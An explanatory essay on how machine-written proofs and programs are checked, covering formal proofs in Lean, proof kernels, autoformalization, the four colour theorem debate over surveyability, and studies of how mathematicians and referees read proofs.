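# How people verify proofs and code written by machines

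## Proofs, programs and what it means to check them

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows a statement must be true, given some agreed starting points. A computer program is a set of instructions that a machine carries out. Mathematicians and engineers build on proofs and programs that other people wrote, and for most of the history of both fields, the main safeguard was that somebody competent read the text before others relied on it. AI systems now write proofs and programs faster than anyone can read them, while software can do part of the checking. How much a person still has to check depends on the kind of text and on what they want to be sure of.

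### Written proofs and formal proofs

A written proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. It leaves routine steps to the reader, and how many it leaves depends on the readers its author had in mind. A standard example shows that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it:

> Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor greater than 1. Squaring both sides gives a² = 2b², so a² is even. Then a is even, say a = 2c. Substituting gives 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even too. Now 2 divides both a and b, which contradicts the choice of a and b.

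The argument leaves two facts unproved. The first is that any fraction can be reduced to lowest terms. The second is that a is even whenever a² is even, which holds because the square of an odd number is odd: (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. A practiced reader supplies both facts without noticing, but a specialist may need an afternoon to fill one such gap in a research paper.

A formal proof is a derivation in a fixed formal language in which every step follows a stated rule, so that a program can check it. Stepan Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, gives David Hilbert's classical definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026). A proof is a finite list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each entry Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last entry is the theorem. Checking the list takes patience but no insight, because the checker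 only compares each entry with the axioms and the earlier entries. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in this form.

Modern formal languages are more convenient than Hilbert's list. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and the most popular one among mathematicians, according to Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who describes using it in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). In Lean the argument about √2 can look like this:

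```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sqrt_two (a b : ℕ) (h : Nat.Coprime a b) : a ^ 2 ≠ 2 * b ^ 2 := by
  intro e
  have ha : 2 ∣ a := Nat.prime_two.dvd_of_dvd_pow ⟨b ^ 2, e⟩
  have ⟨c, hc⟩ := ha
  have e' : b ^ 2 = 2 * c ^ 2 := by rw [hc] at e; linarith
  have hb : 2 ∣ b := Nat.prime_two.dvd_of_dvd_pow ⟨c ^ 2, e'⟩
  exact Nat.not_coprime_of_dvd_of_dvd (by norm_num) ha hb h
```

- `import Mathlib` loads Mathlib, a shared library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics.
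- The line that begins with `theorem` is the statement. It takes two natural numbers a and b and an assumption, labeled `h`, that they are coprime (have no common factor greater than 1). After the colon comes the claim that a² does not equal 2b². The proof starts after `by`.
- `intro e` supposes the opposite, that a² = 2b², and labels this supposition `e`. What remains is to reach a contradiction.
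- The line for `ha` establishes that 2 divides a (the sign `∣` means "divides"). It cites a library theorem: a prime that divides a power of a number divides the number. The angle brackets hold the evidence that 2 divides a², namely that a² is 2 times b².
- The next line gives the name c to half of a and records the equation a = 2c as `hc`.
- The line for `e'` derives b² = 2c². The command `rw` replaces a by 2c in the equation `e`, and `linarith`, a search procedure for simple arithmetic, does the remaining algebra.
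- The line for `hb` repeats the divisibility argument for b.
- The last line cites a theorem that two numbers with a common divisor greater than 1 are not coprime, which contradicts `h`. The small insertion `by norm_num` proves that 2 is greater than 1.

Even this text is shorthand, because commands such as `linarith` are small programs, called tactics, that generate a longer derivation the reader doesn't see.

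The Lean statement also mentions neither √2 nor fractions. A reader has to notice that if √2 were a fraction a/b in lowest terms, then a² would equal 2b², and Lean does not check that step. Without the assumption `h`, the claim would be false, because a = 0 and b = 0 satisfy a² = 2b². Mathlib contains another version that uses the library's own definitions of "square root" and "irrational", which a reader then has to read or trust.

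### Proof assistants, kernels and autoformalization

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, in which people or AI systems write formal proofs and a program checks them. Only the kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, can accept or reject the finished derivation. If the Lean tactic `linarith` had a fault and produced a false step, the kernel would reject the result, just as it would reject a false step from an unreliable AI system. Proof assistants are useful for machine-written proofs because the check depends on the kernel, not on who or what wrote the proof. Kernels can also have faults, as Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

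For decades the obstacle to formal proof was labor. The software engineer Adam Langley recalls in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that the developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and implementing it, and wrote more than twenty lines of proof for every line of program. Formal proofs in mathematics were similarly laborious, because a formal proof must include each trivial step and can cite only mathematics that somebody has already formalized.

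Autoformalization, in which an AI system translates written mathematics into a proof assistant's language, removes much of that labor. Taylor distinguishes it from "semi-autoformalization", in which a person guides the definitions and statements and the AI system does the rest. Taylor says that about ten hours of classes were enough preparation to check later that an AI system had formalized Taylor's papers correctly.

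The technique became dependable very recently. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, a May 2026 paper from Meta claimed to formalize 26 textbooks but was full of errors. By November, experts were satisfied with formalizations of far harder material. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization in principle but warn that doing it hastily would probably cause lasting damage.

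### Programs, tests, specifications and code review

A program turns inputs into outputs, and the most common way to check one is to run it. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the actual output with the expected one. Each test covers only one input, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try.

A specification is a precise statement of what a program is supposed to do. Once somebody has written one in a formal language, people can try to prove that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. De Moura gave an example in a 2026 talk, *Lean*. A general-purpose AI system had rewritten zlib, a compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and the AI system then proved that, for any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. This theorem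 is the specification, and it fits in three lines. It doesn't cover speed or the size of the output, so a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both left their data unchanged would also meet it.

In code review, a person reads a change to a program before it is accepted. The reviewer checks whether the change does what its author claims, whether it breaks anything elsewhere, and whether the next engineer will be able to work with it. The closest equivalent in mathematics is refereeing, where a journal asks a specialist to read a paper before publication. Neither process has a fixed point at which the reader can call the check complete.

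Nesterov points out that people judge software by whether it runs, and that they happily use neural networks that play superb chess although nobody can explain what insight the numbers inside them encode. Mathematicians, however, have mostly expected a proof to give insight as well as be correct.

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether a proof or program has been verified may be asking whether each step follows, whether the statement matches what its author meant, whether anyone understands why it holds, or whether it matters. Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others.

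A kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows. People can check this too, but it takes them a lot of work. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that several mathematicians had been checking the argument intensively for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap, and that Wiles needed about a year to repair it. Smaller errors can also invalidate a proof. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog of the formalization expert Kevin Buzzard, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers it released in October 2026 because of a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code.

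A formal proof can be valid and still prove the wrong statement. In *Asking the Right Question* (2026), Brando Miranda observes that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is long but its statement is short, so a person who has a formal proof needs to confirm only that the Lean statement expresses the theorem, which is much less work than checking the proof. Miranda considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof. Buzzard, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, counted around 38 of OpenAI's 290 Lean files that do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. For a program, the corresponding question is whether the specification expresses what the program is meant to do.

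People may not understand a proof even when its steps and statement are both correct. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a difficult proof he still had doubts about. A team under Johan Commelin verified and even simplified it "without fully understanding the proof", according to slides from the Lean project (2026). Understanding can also come before correctness, as with Wiles, whose plan was sound enough to survive the gap in his proof. Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about what it means to understand a proof and whether checking one requires understanding it.

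A correct result may still have little value. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers who has edited a journal, notes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but of no interest. Judgments of value also depend on what people hope to gain from a result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but he expected some to become useful if the relevant mathematicians came to understand the ideas in them.

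### More text than anyone can read

Two releases in the autumn of 2026 show the scale of machine-written mathematics. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. One of the papers runs to 199 pages. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 percent; other counts range from a third to 45 percent. The rest needed human readers, and a long technical paper can take years to referee, as the mathematician Melissa Lee notes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had released a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its Claude agents produced in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in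 Lean* gives its size as 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. People wrote one line, the statement of the goal. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one reader would need almost fifteen years to read the 10.5 million lines. By November, Anthropic's researchers could repeat the eleven-day job in 30 hours.

No one will read that proof from end to end. Langley argues that, at least in theory, no one needs to, because once the statement is correct, all that matters is that a proof exists. Anthropic is more cautious about its own achievement. It says a formal proof should not replace an exposition that people can understand, though it may be the only feasible way to keep up with what AI systems produce. These positions raise the question of which kinds of checking require a person to redo the reasoning, which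 applies to programs as much as to proofs.

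## Whether a proof nobody has read can give knowledge

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with the help of a computation too long for a person to check. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether people who rely on such a proof know the theorem or merely have good evidence for it. Much of the argument concerns surveyability, that is, whether a human reader can go through a proof and take it in.

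### Surveyability

A surveyable proof may be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short argument that four colors are enough for any map, and its flaw went unnoticed for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found it. A proof with more steps than anyone could read is unsurveyable, but it may still be correct.

Surveyability is also different from formalizability. A proof is formalizable if someone could turn it into a formal proof, but the added steps usually make it harder to survey. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, notes that the two ideals often conflict. Length also affects surveyability but doesn't determine it. A reader can easily survey a proof with a thousand cases if one remark covers them all, but may be unable to follow a single page of dense symbols.

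Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. B. Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if a reader can check every step, and globally surveyable if a reader can grasp why those steps establish the theorem. Students often meet proofs that they can check line by line without seeing why the whole proof works. With the proof of the four-color theorem, a reader can see why the whole proof works but can't check every step.

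### The four-color theorem

Appel and Haken trace the problem to 1852, when Francis Guthrie asked whether four colors are enough to color any map so that countries with a common border have different colors. (Countries that touch only at a point may share a color.)

The proof starts from the assumption that some map needs five colors. Take the one with the fewest countries, so that every smaller map needs at most four colors. If this map contained a country with three neighbors, we could shrink that country to a point, color the remaining map with four colors, and put the country back. Its neighbors would use at most three colors, leaving a fourth for the country itself. The map would then need only four colors, which contradicts the assumption, so it can't contain a country with three neighbors.

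Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if it can't occur in the smallest map that needs five colors. They call a list of arrangements unavoidable if every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of them. Anyone who finds an unavoidable list of reducible arrangements has proved the four-color theorem, because the smallest map that needs five colors would have to contain an arrangement that can't occur in it.

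Kempe's list had four members, countries with two, three, four and five neighbors, and his argument failed for the last. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced the list with 1,478 larger arrangements, by Womack's count. They proved that the new list was unavoidable with an argument that a person could check in a month or two, and they used a computer to prove that its members were reducible. Each arrangement sits inside a ring of countries. The program tested whether the possible colorings of the ring could extend to the countries inside, if necessary after an exchange of colors elsewhere on the map. One ring of size 14 had 199,291 colorings and took about ten minutes. The whole run took more than 1,200 hours on an IBM mainframe. The journal's referees checked the human part from the authors' notes and the computer part with an independent program.

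According to Secco and Pereira, Appel later recalled that listeners over forty at an early talk would not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty would not believe a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation. In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in the proof, which Appel and Haken judged harmless to the result. Other mathematicians have since published a newer proof and a fully formal one, but these also need a computer. Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that mathematicians still did not fully understand the theorem.

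### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made the case famous in a 1979 article. The argument depends on an old distinction. People know something a priori if their justification for believing it doesn't rest on experience, and a posteriori, or empirically, if it does. Philosophers had usually treated mathematics as the clearest example of a priori knowledge. As Womack and Secco and Pereira reconstruct it, the argument runs as follows:

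1. Proofs convince mathematicians, mathematicians can survey them, and someone could formalize them.
2. The four-color proof convinces mathematicians, and most of them believe that someone could formalize it, but nobody can survey it, because nobody can work through the check of reducibility.
3. Mathematicians accept the result of that check because they trust the computer, and this trust rests on empirical facts about the machine and the program.
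4. Mathematicians therefore know the four-color theorem only a posteriori, and anyone who calls it a theorem has changed the concept of proof so that it includes a kind of experiment.

Tymoczko illustrated the third premise with a story about Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, but then begins to justify some steps by saying that the proof is too long to write down and that he has verified it. Other Martians can only sometimes reconstruct the missing steps. Simon's reputation is so great that they accept the results anyway, build on them, and cite them with the words "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that "by computer" has the same role in the four-color proof. If we accept "by computer" but not "Simon says", we must have better evidence that computers are reliable, and that evidence can't itself be a surveyable proof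 of the missing step.

Womack answers that we know how computers work but have no idea how Simon works. This separates the two cases but doesn't refute the premise, because our knowledge of how computers work is largely physics and engineering, the kind of empirical knowledge Tymoczko had in mind.

Tymoczko also imagined a supercomputer that reports a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, with a derivation too long for anyone to understand, and asked whether mathematicians would then give up arithmetic. They surely wouldn't, at least not at once, but they would be nearly as suspicious if a respected colleague reported the same thing. The example mostly shows people's confidence in arithmetic rather than anything particular to computers.

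The second premise is weaker than it looks. Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes uses "survey" for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it step by step. Nobody can check the four-color computation step by step, so the proof is not locally surveyable. But a mathematician can read the two papers and see what the program does to each arrangement and why the theorem follows if every arrangement passes, so in that sense the proof is globally surveyable. Tymoczko even conceded that a complete printout of the computation would be of little use to mathematicians, which suggests that more was missing than a step-by-step reading.

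### Replies from Teller and from Detlefsen and Luker

Paul Teller objected to the first premise in 1980. He argued that people want proofs to be surveyable so that they can check that they are correct, and that surveyability is not part of what makes something a proof. If a good mathematician writes an argument that a reader can't follow, it doesn't become a proof in a different sense. The same holds when no human can follow an argument and a computer has carried it out by the usual methods. Mathematicians have always extended their means of checking, with pencil and paper, log tables and calculators, and Teller saw the computer as one more extension.

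This is a good answer to half of Tymoczko's conclusion because it explains why nobody needs a new concept of proof. It doesn't explain how anyone knows that a particular unread proof is correct, and that knowledge could still be empirical. Dag Prawitz later took roughly this position. According to Secco and Pereira, he agrees with Tymoczko that people know the four-color theorem only a posteriori, but thinks that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

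Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, accepted that the four-color proof rests on empirical evidence and denied that this was new. They took one of Tymoczko's own examples of a priori proof, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Write the numbers in two rows, 1 to 50 from left to right and, beneath them, 100 down to 51. Each of the fifty columns adds up to 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. Detlefsen and Luker argued that a person who accepts this result relies on four things:

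- the method of calculation is mathematically sound;
- the procedure actually used is a correct version of that method;
- whoever or whatever calculates carries out the procedure correctly;
- the reported result is the one the calculation produced.

These are the same things a person has to trust in the four-color case. A defender of a priori mathematics could reply that a calculation consists of tiny steps, each obvious to the intellect. Detlefsen and Luker answer that the steps are mechanical operations on physical marks, and that people perform them without insight into what the marks stand for.

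If they are right, Tymoczko can no longer contrast the four-color theorem with the rest of mathematics, but we must also accept that nearly every proof containing a calculation is partly empirical. Shelley Stillwell objected in 1992 that grasping a proof is different from having beliefs about particular marks on a particular page. Someone who understands how to add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on could write the calculation out again in different handwriting or do it mentally. The objection works well for this sum, but less well for the four-color theorem's 1,200 hours of computing, because nobody has that calculation in mind.

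### Burge and trust by default

Detlefsen and Luker assume that if a piece of reasoning would fail without some empirical fact, then the reasoning rests on that fact. The philosopher Tyler Burge rejected this assumption in a 1998 essay on computer proof, which begins with the role of memory. By the last page of a long proof, anyone working through it remembers most of the earlier steps only as results, and relies on having proved them correctly. Yet no mathematical paper includes the reliability of its author's memory as a premise. If it were a premise, nobody could know the conclusion of a long proof a priori, and mathematicians would have to test their memories before they trusted their theorems.

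Burge concluded that memory in reasoning is "purely preservative". Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that such a process adds nothing to a belief's justification and simply keeps the belief available for later use. Memory has to work for the reasoning to succeed, but the reasoner infers the conclusion from the earlier steps, not from the fact that memory works. The reasoner has a default right to rely on memory, which Burge calls an entitlement. A person can have an entitlement without being able to give reasons for it, and can lose it on finding evidence that something has gone wrong.

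Burge extended the idea to other people. His principle, which Begby quotes in *Cognition through Understanding*, is that we may accept what someone presents to us as true if we understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. Most people first learned Pythagoras's theorem from a teacher, without a proof. Burge held that they could still know it a priori, because a mathematician somewhere did, and the report passed that knowledge on as memory would. The four-color program does the reasoning its programmers would have done, so in Burge's view they were entitled to accept its output and had a priori grounds for the four-color theorem. A thermometer is different, because nobody who reads one is relying on a piece of reasoning.

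The most serious objection came from Burge, who by 2013 regarded one part of this view as a large mistake, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*. He came to think that all knowledge gained from another person's words is at least slightly empirical, because one has to see or hear the words. He still held that people may trust what others tell them by default, without first inferring that the speaker is reliable.

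The encyclopedia doesn't apply the change to computers, but it seems to cover printouts too, since somebody has to read them. A mathematician also has to read a written proof, but the marks in it prompt her to reason, and when she follows a step she sees for herself that it holds. When a program reports only that all the arrangements passed, the reader has nothing but the report. Only the default right to trust is left of Burge's argument, but that is probably the part that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a computation. Begby suspects that the distinction between a priori and empirical support is too crude to sort the complicated cases.

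### Opaque models and transparent checkers

The philosophers Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, apply Burge's 1998 view to AI. They say that Appel and Haken's program was "mathematically transparent" to its authors. The authors knew the procedure, could see how the code carried it out, and could in principle have said at any moment which arrangement the program was examining and how. (Duede and Davey describe the task as checking that each of 1,834 graphs can be colored with four colors. The actual test was the harder one about extending colorings of a ring, but their argument doesn't depend on the difference.)

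A trained neural network is not transparent in this way. Duede and Davey imagine a mathematician who trains one to recognize four-colorable graphs. It makes no mistakes on the test graphs, then classifies all of Appel and Haken's graphs as four-colorable. The mathematician now has strong evidence of the kind that a good track record provides. But nobody can say what procedure the network used, so nobody can treat its output as their own reasoning done by other means. Language models have the same limitation. Burge had discussed a human version, a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow, and thought we have no a priori warrant for believing such a person. He therefore agrees with Tymoczko about Simon, though they disagree about the computer.

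Duede and Davey's second claim is that mathematicians can get around the limitation if the opaque system writes out a complete formal proof instead of giving only a verdict. The proof may be too long for anyone to read, but a separate program can check that it starts from axioms and that every step follows a permitted rule. People can understand this program completely, because it does what a patient human checker would do. When it accepts the proof, they learn that a correct proof exists and therefore that the theorem is true. Their knowledge comes from the checker, so it doesn't depend on how the proof was produced.

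This is the best philosophical case for relying on proofs that nobody has read, and it describes fairly well what happens when an AI system writes Lean. It has three weak points:

- **The a priori label.** The argument relies on the view of computers that Burge's later change of mind puts in doubt. Without that view, the checker still gives knowledge, but knowledge that is partly empirical.
- **Transparent to whom?** Appel and Haken understood their own program. Most people who use a proof assistant have never read its kernel, so they trust the people who have. Womack quotes a related remark by Michael Resnik, that probably nobody involved in the four-color computation knew all the mathematics, electronics and physics needed to explain why its output was good evidence.
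- **The statement.** The formal statement may still be the wrong one, and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argues that no kernel can rule this out. Xena similarly advises readers to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before they conclude anything from it.

The second and third points don't defeat the argument, but they limit who can use it. A person who understands the checker and has read the formal statement is in the position Duede and Davey describe, but the position of someone who has only read a press release is much closer to that of the Martians.

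### Surveyable programs

Ludwig Wittgenstein had connected proof with surveyability decades before the four-color theorem was proved. In the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, he counted a structure as a proof only if people can easily reproduce it and tell for certain whether they have the same proof again. Stuart Shanker inferred in 1987 that Appel and Haken had proved nothing and had only solved the problem by experiment. Secco and Pereira disagree, arguing that only the description of the procedure has to be surveyable, and that a description of an algorithm also works as a rule for carrying it out. Appel had defended the proof in similar terms, as "easily replicable", because it uses a small number of simple algorithms repeatedly and any reader who has doubts can program them again.

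Journals have adopted much the same standard. The Annals of Mathematics promises on its *Editorial Board* page to referee the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the traditional way. Referees may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how its authors guarded against errors, for instance by repeating calculations or by writing "transparent surveyable code". The journal calls code surveyable if "an interested person can readily check that the code is essentially operating as claimed". The London Mathematical Society uses the same definition, and neither publisher asks anyone to survey the computation itself.

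Nobody can survey a large neural network in this sense. Anyone applying the standard to an AI-written formal proof would have to apply it to the checker, and Duede and Davey reach the same conclusion. The Annals' *Submission Guidelines* also require authors to be human, declare any use of AI, and take full responsibility for the correctness of what they submit. The guidelines don't specify how authors should satisfy themselves that a proof is correct, but they do ensure that some person has vouched for it.

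### Friedman's objection

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in mathematics in Montreal, thinks vouching of this kind falls short of knowledge. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he says he believes claims that people have verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He says he does not know that OpenAI's October results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

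The standard comes from Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing without being entirely convinced of it. Friedman grants that nobody could live by this rule in ordinary life, where the senses may deceive us, but mathematicians can because their objects are abstract. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, a person tries to picture a straight line that meets a circle in three points, fails, and comes away convinced that two is the maximum. Doubt filters out the false claim and also improves the person's mental picture of lines and circles. Friedman accepts that Lean mechanizes the skeptic's role in mathematics, but he finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own doubt.

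The blogger sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, takes the opposite view of a bigger result. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, and the astrophysicist Angela Collier mocked the idea of claiming credit for 250,000 pages that nobody can check. sunshowers replies that people can check them. A formal system is meant to separate a statement's validity from anyone's understanding of it, so anyone who trusts the system and the software needs nothing more to accept the result.

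"Authority" seems the wrong word for what Lean provides, at least for someone who runs the check. Anyone with a computer can run Lean's kernel on Alpöge's files, and anyone with enough patience can read the kernel or write another one, whereas the Martians can't examine or repeat Simon's verification. Friedman is more convincing about people who only hear that a proof has passed, because they rely on somebody's word, as most people do for most of mathematics.

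Suppose Friedman is right all the same. Then nobody knows a theorem whose only proof is a formal one that no person has studied, however good their reasons for believing it, and nobody knows any later result that depends on it. The standard also has consequences far beyond AI, because mathematicians routinely cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, and by Friedman's standard they don't know those either. The standard is therefore too strict as an account of what mathematicians collectively know. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) are just as critical of OpenAI's release, but their test depends on the community's reading and criticism rather than each person's conviction.

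For people who only want to rely on a theorem, little would change. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization. A belief can be reliable whether or not it counts as knowledge in Friedman's sense. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, retells Terence Tao's thought experiment about a cancer treatment that an AI system has designed. The treatment comes with a formal certificate and has passed a large clinical trial, but no human understands how the system found it. Critics replied that a dying patient would of course take it. The patient needs the treatment to work, but a mathematician who hopes to use the idea behind a proof on another problem needs to have studied the proof, even if it has a certificate.

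## How mathematicians check a written proof

A mathematician who studies a written proof has to supply what its author left out. Suppose an author writes that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, "being a product of three consecutive numbers", without explaining further. The reader first has to factor the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1). Among any three consecutive whole numbers, at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3, and a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. Researchers who study how people read proofs call this kind of unstated reason a warrant. A reader may work out the warrant, remember it, test an example such as n = 4, which gives 60, or decide to trust the author on such a small point.

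In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022), the mathematician Dierk Schleicher contrasts the formal definition of proof with a practical one, in which a proof is a sequence of arguments "that convinces an educated reader". Mathematicians usually reconcile the two by saying that a reader may ask for more detail at any step, and again at each new step, until the answers reach the axioms. In practice nobody does this for a whole paper. Readers ask about the steps that look doubtful, so the check depends on how well they judge which steps to question.

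### The standard view and a million steps

According to what philosophers call the standard view, a written proof is correct if it shows that a formal proof of the theorem exists. The philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad holds a firm version of this view. He writes that a referee's judgment "stands or falls with the existence of such a formal derivation", whether or not the referee realizes this. *Accepted proofs* (2023) quotes this passage to dispute it.

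Jody Azzouni proposed a weaker version in 2004, in which ordinary proofs "indicate" formal ones but don't abbreviate them, and a written proof need not point to one particular formal proof. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, quotes the main argument for this view, which is that formal proofs in the background would explain why mathematicians agree readily about proofs in ordinary language, even though no machine could check those proofs as they stand.

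The standard view has difficulty explaining how someone who has read ten pages can vouch for a formal proof. The formal proof of a research theorem may have a million steps, and one wrong step invalidates it. A reader who misjudged only one step in 100,000 would make ten mistakes on average, and would get through all million steps without a mistake about once in 22,000 attempts. The written proof contains less information than the formal one, and as Avigad says, having less information "can hardly provide more confidence".

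Avigad made that remark to set up a puzzle, though *Accepted proofs* treats it as an argument for formal proofs. The answer, in *Reliability of Mathematical Inference* (2021), is that mathematicians organize their work so that small mistakes rarely do much harm. They divide a long argument into lemmas with short statements. If the proof of one lemma contains a mistake, proving that lemma another way repairs the whole argument. They state results in general terms, which removes details where a mistake could go unnoticed. They also test new claims on familiar examples and look for second proofs of important theorems. A reader can therefore be confident that a formal proof exists without going through anything like a million steps.

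This is a convincing explanation of why published mathematics is as reliable as it is, but it depends on how the author worked as well as on what the reader sees. Someone can divide a text into lemmas without testing any of them on an example, and the page will look the same as if they had tested them all.

Yehuda Rav argued, against the standard view, that the meanings of mathematical terms connect the steps of a proof, and that no formal calculation can capture them. If somebody translated a written proof into a formal language and a program rejected it, he pointed out, we would suspect the translation before we doubted the theorem. If the program accepted it, he thought, we would learn only that the translation and the checking had gone well.

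Pelc shares Rav's opposition to formalism but thinks Rav goes too far here, because an accepted derivation would be a good reason to believe the theorem, even if it told us nothing about the written proof. Pelc's own objection is about length. He imagines journals that require a machine-checked derivation of at most 1,000 steps with every paper, where a step may cite an earlier theorem. He grants that this would give readers better grounds for believing what they read. But nobody knew whether such derivations were feasible for most theorems, so he concluded that the mere idea of one could not add any confidence. This objection is much weaker now that a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exists. Rav's point about translation still holds, because an AI system can supply a correct Lean file with an incorrect paper.

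### Mathematicians at work

Education researchers and psychologists have watched mathematicians check proofs, though mostly very short ones. For *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber observed eight mathematicians as they judged purported proofs, and then interviewed them. To check a doubtful step, they sometimes constructed a rigorous argument, sometimes used informal reasoning, and sometimes tried examples. They also read a proof differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written it.

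Eight people are too few to show how common these habits are, but the last one matters for machine-written proofs. A reader who lets a mathematician skip a step relies on long experience of what mathematicians get right, and nobody has comparable experience with an AI system released last month.

Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates for *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012). The students spent proportionately more time on surface features. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpreted as a search for the justification connecting one line to the next. The experiment used short proofs, so it can't show how well readers would find a justification that appears a hundred pages earlier, as it may in a long machine-written paper.

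The mathematicians in that experiment also seemed to disagree about which proofs were valid. Inglis, Alcock, Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos followed this up in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), asking 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. Its conclusion is that the integral of 1/x is ln x. It starts from the formula for the integral of xᵏ, which holds for every k except −1, and lets k approach −1. It assumes without justification that the integral of the limit equals the limit of the integrals. Roughly a quarter of the mathematicians called the argument valid and the rest invalid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians, and most of those who accepted it still called it valid after the researchers told them of an objection.

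This is a problem for Azzouni's view, which was supposed to explain why mathematicians agree so readily. It is less of a problem for the standard view. The theorem is true and a competent reader can fill the gap, so the two groups may have differed only about how much a proof may leave out. Anyone who relies on a single expert's report about an AI-written proof should still find out what that expert means by "valid".

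Mathematicians usually read proofs for reasons other than checking them. In *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs* (2014), Mejía-Ramos and Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians. The respondents commonly said that they read published proofs for ideas to use in their own work, and that publication in a respected journal made them more confident that a proof was correct. If these self-reports are accurate, many readers of a published proof add little to the journal's check. A proof that a company posts on GitHub has not had that check.

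### What referees do

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) collects evidence that referees check less than outsiders assume. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson believed that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Christian Greiffenhagen interviewed editors of leading journals and found that they first ask for quick opinions on a paper's importance. The check for correctness comes later and takes a long time, and it never guarantees that the paper is correct.

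Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the mistake, because claimed proofs of this result nearly always contain one and few number theorists would agree to search for it. The reviewer advised Fukui to formalize the argument in Lean, which he did with AI coding agents. In the last step, he had to write down, as a separate claim, something his manuscript had used without proof.

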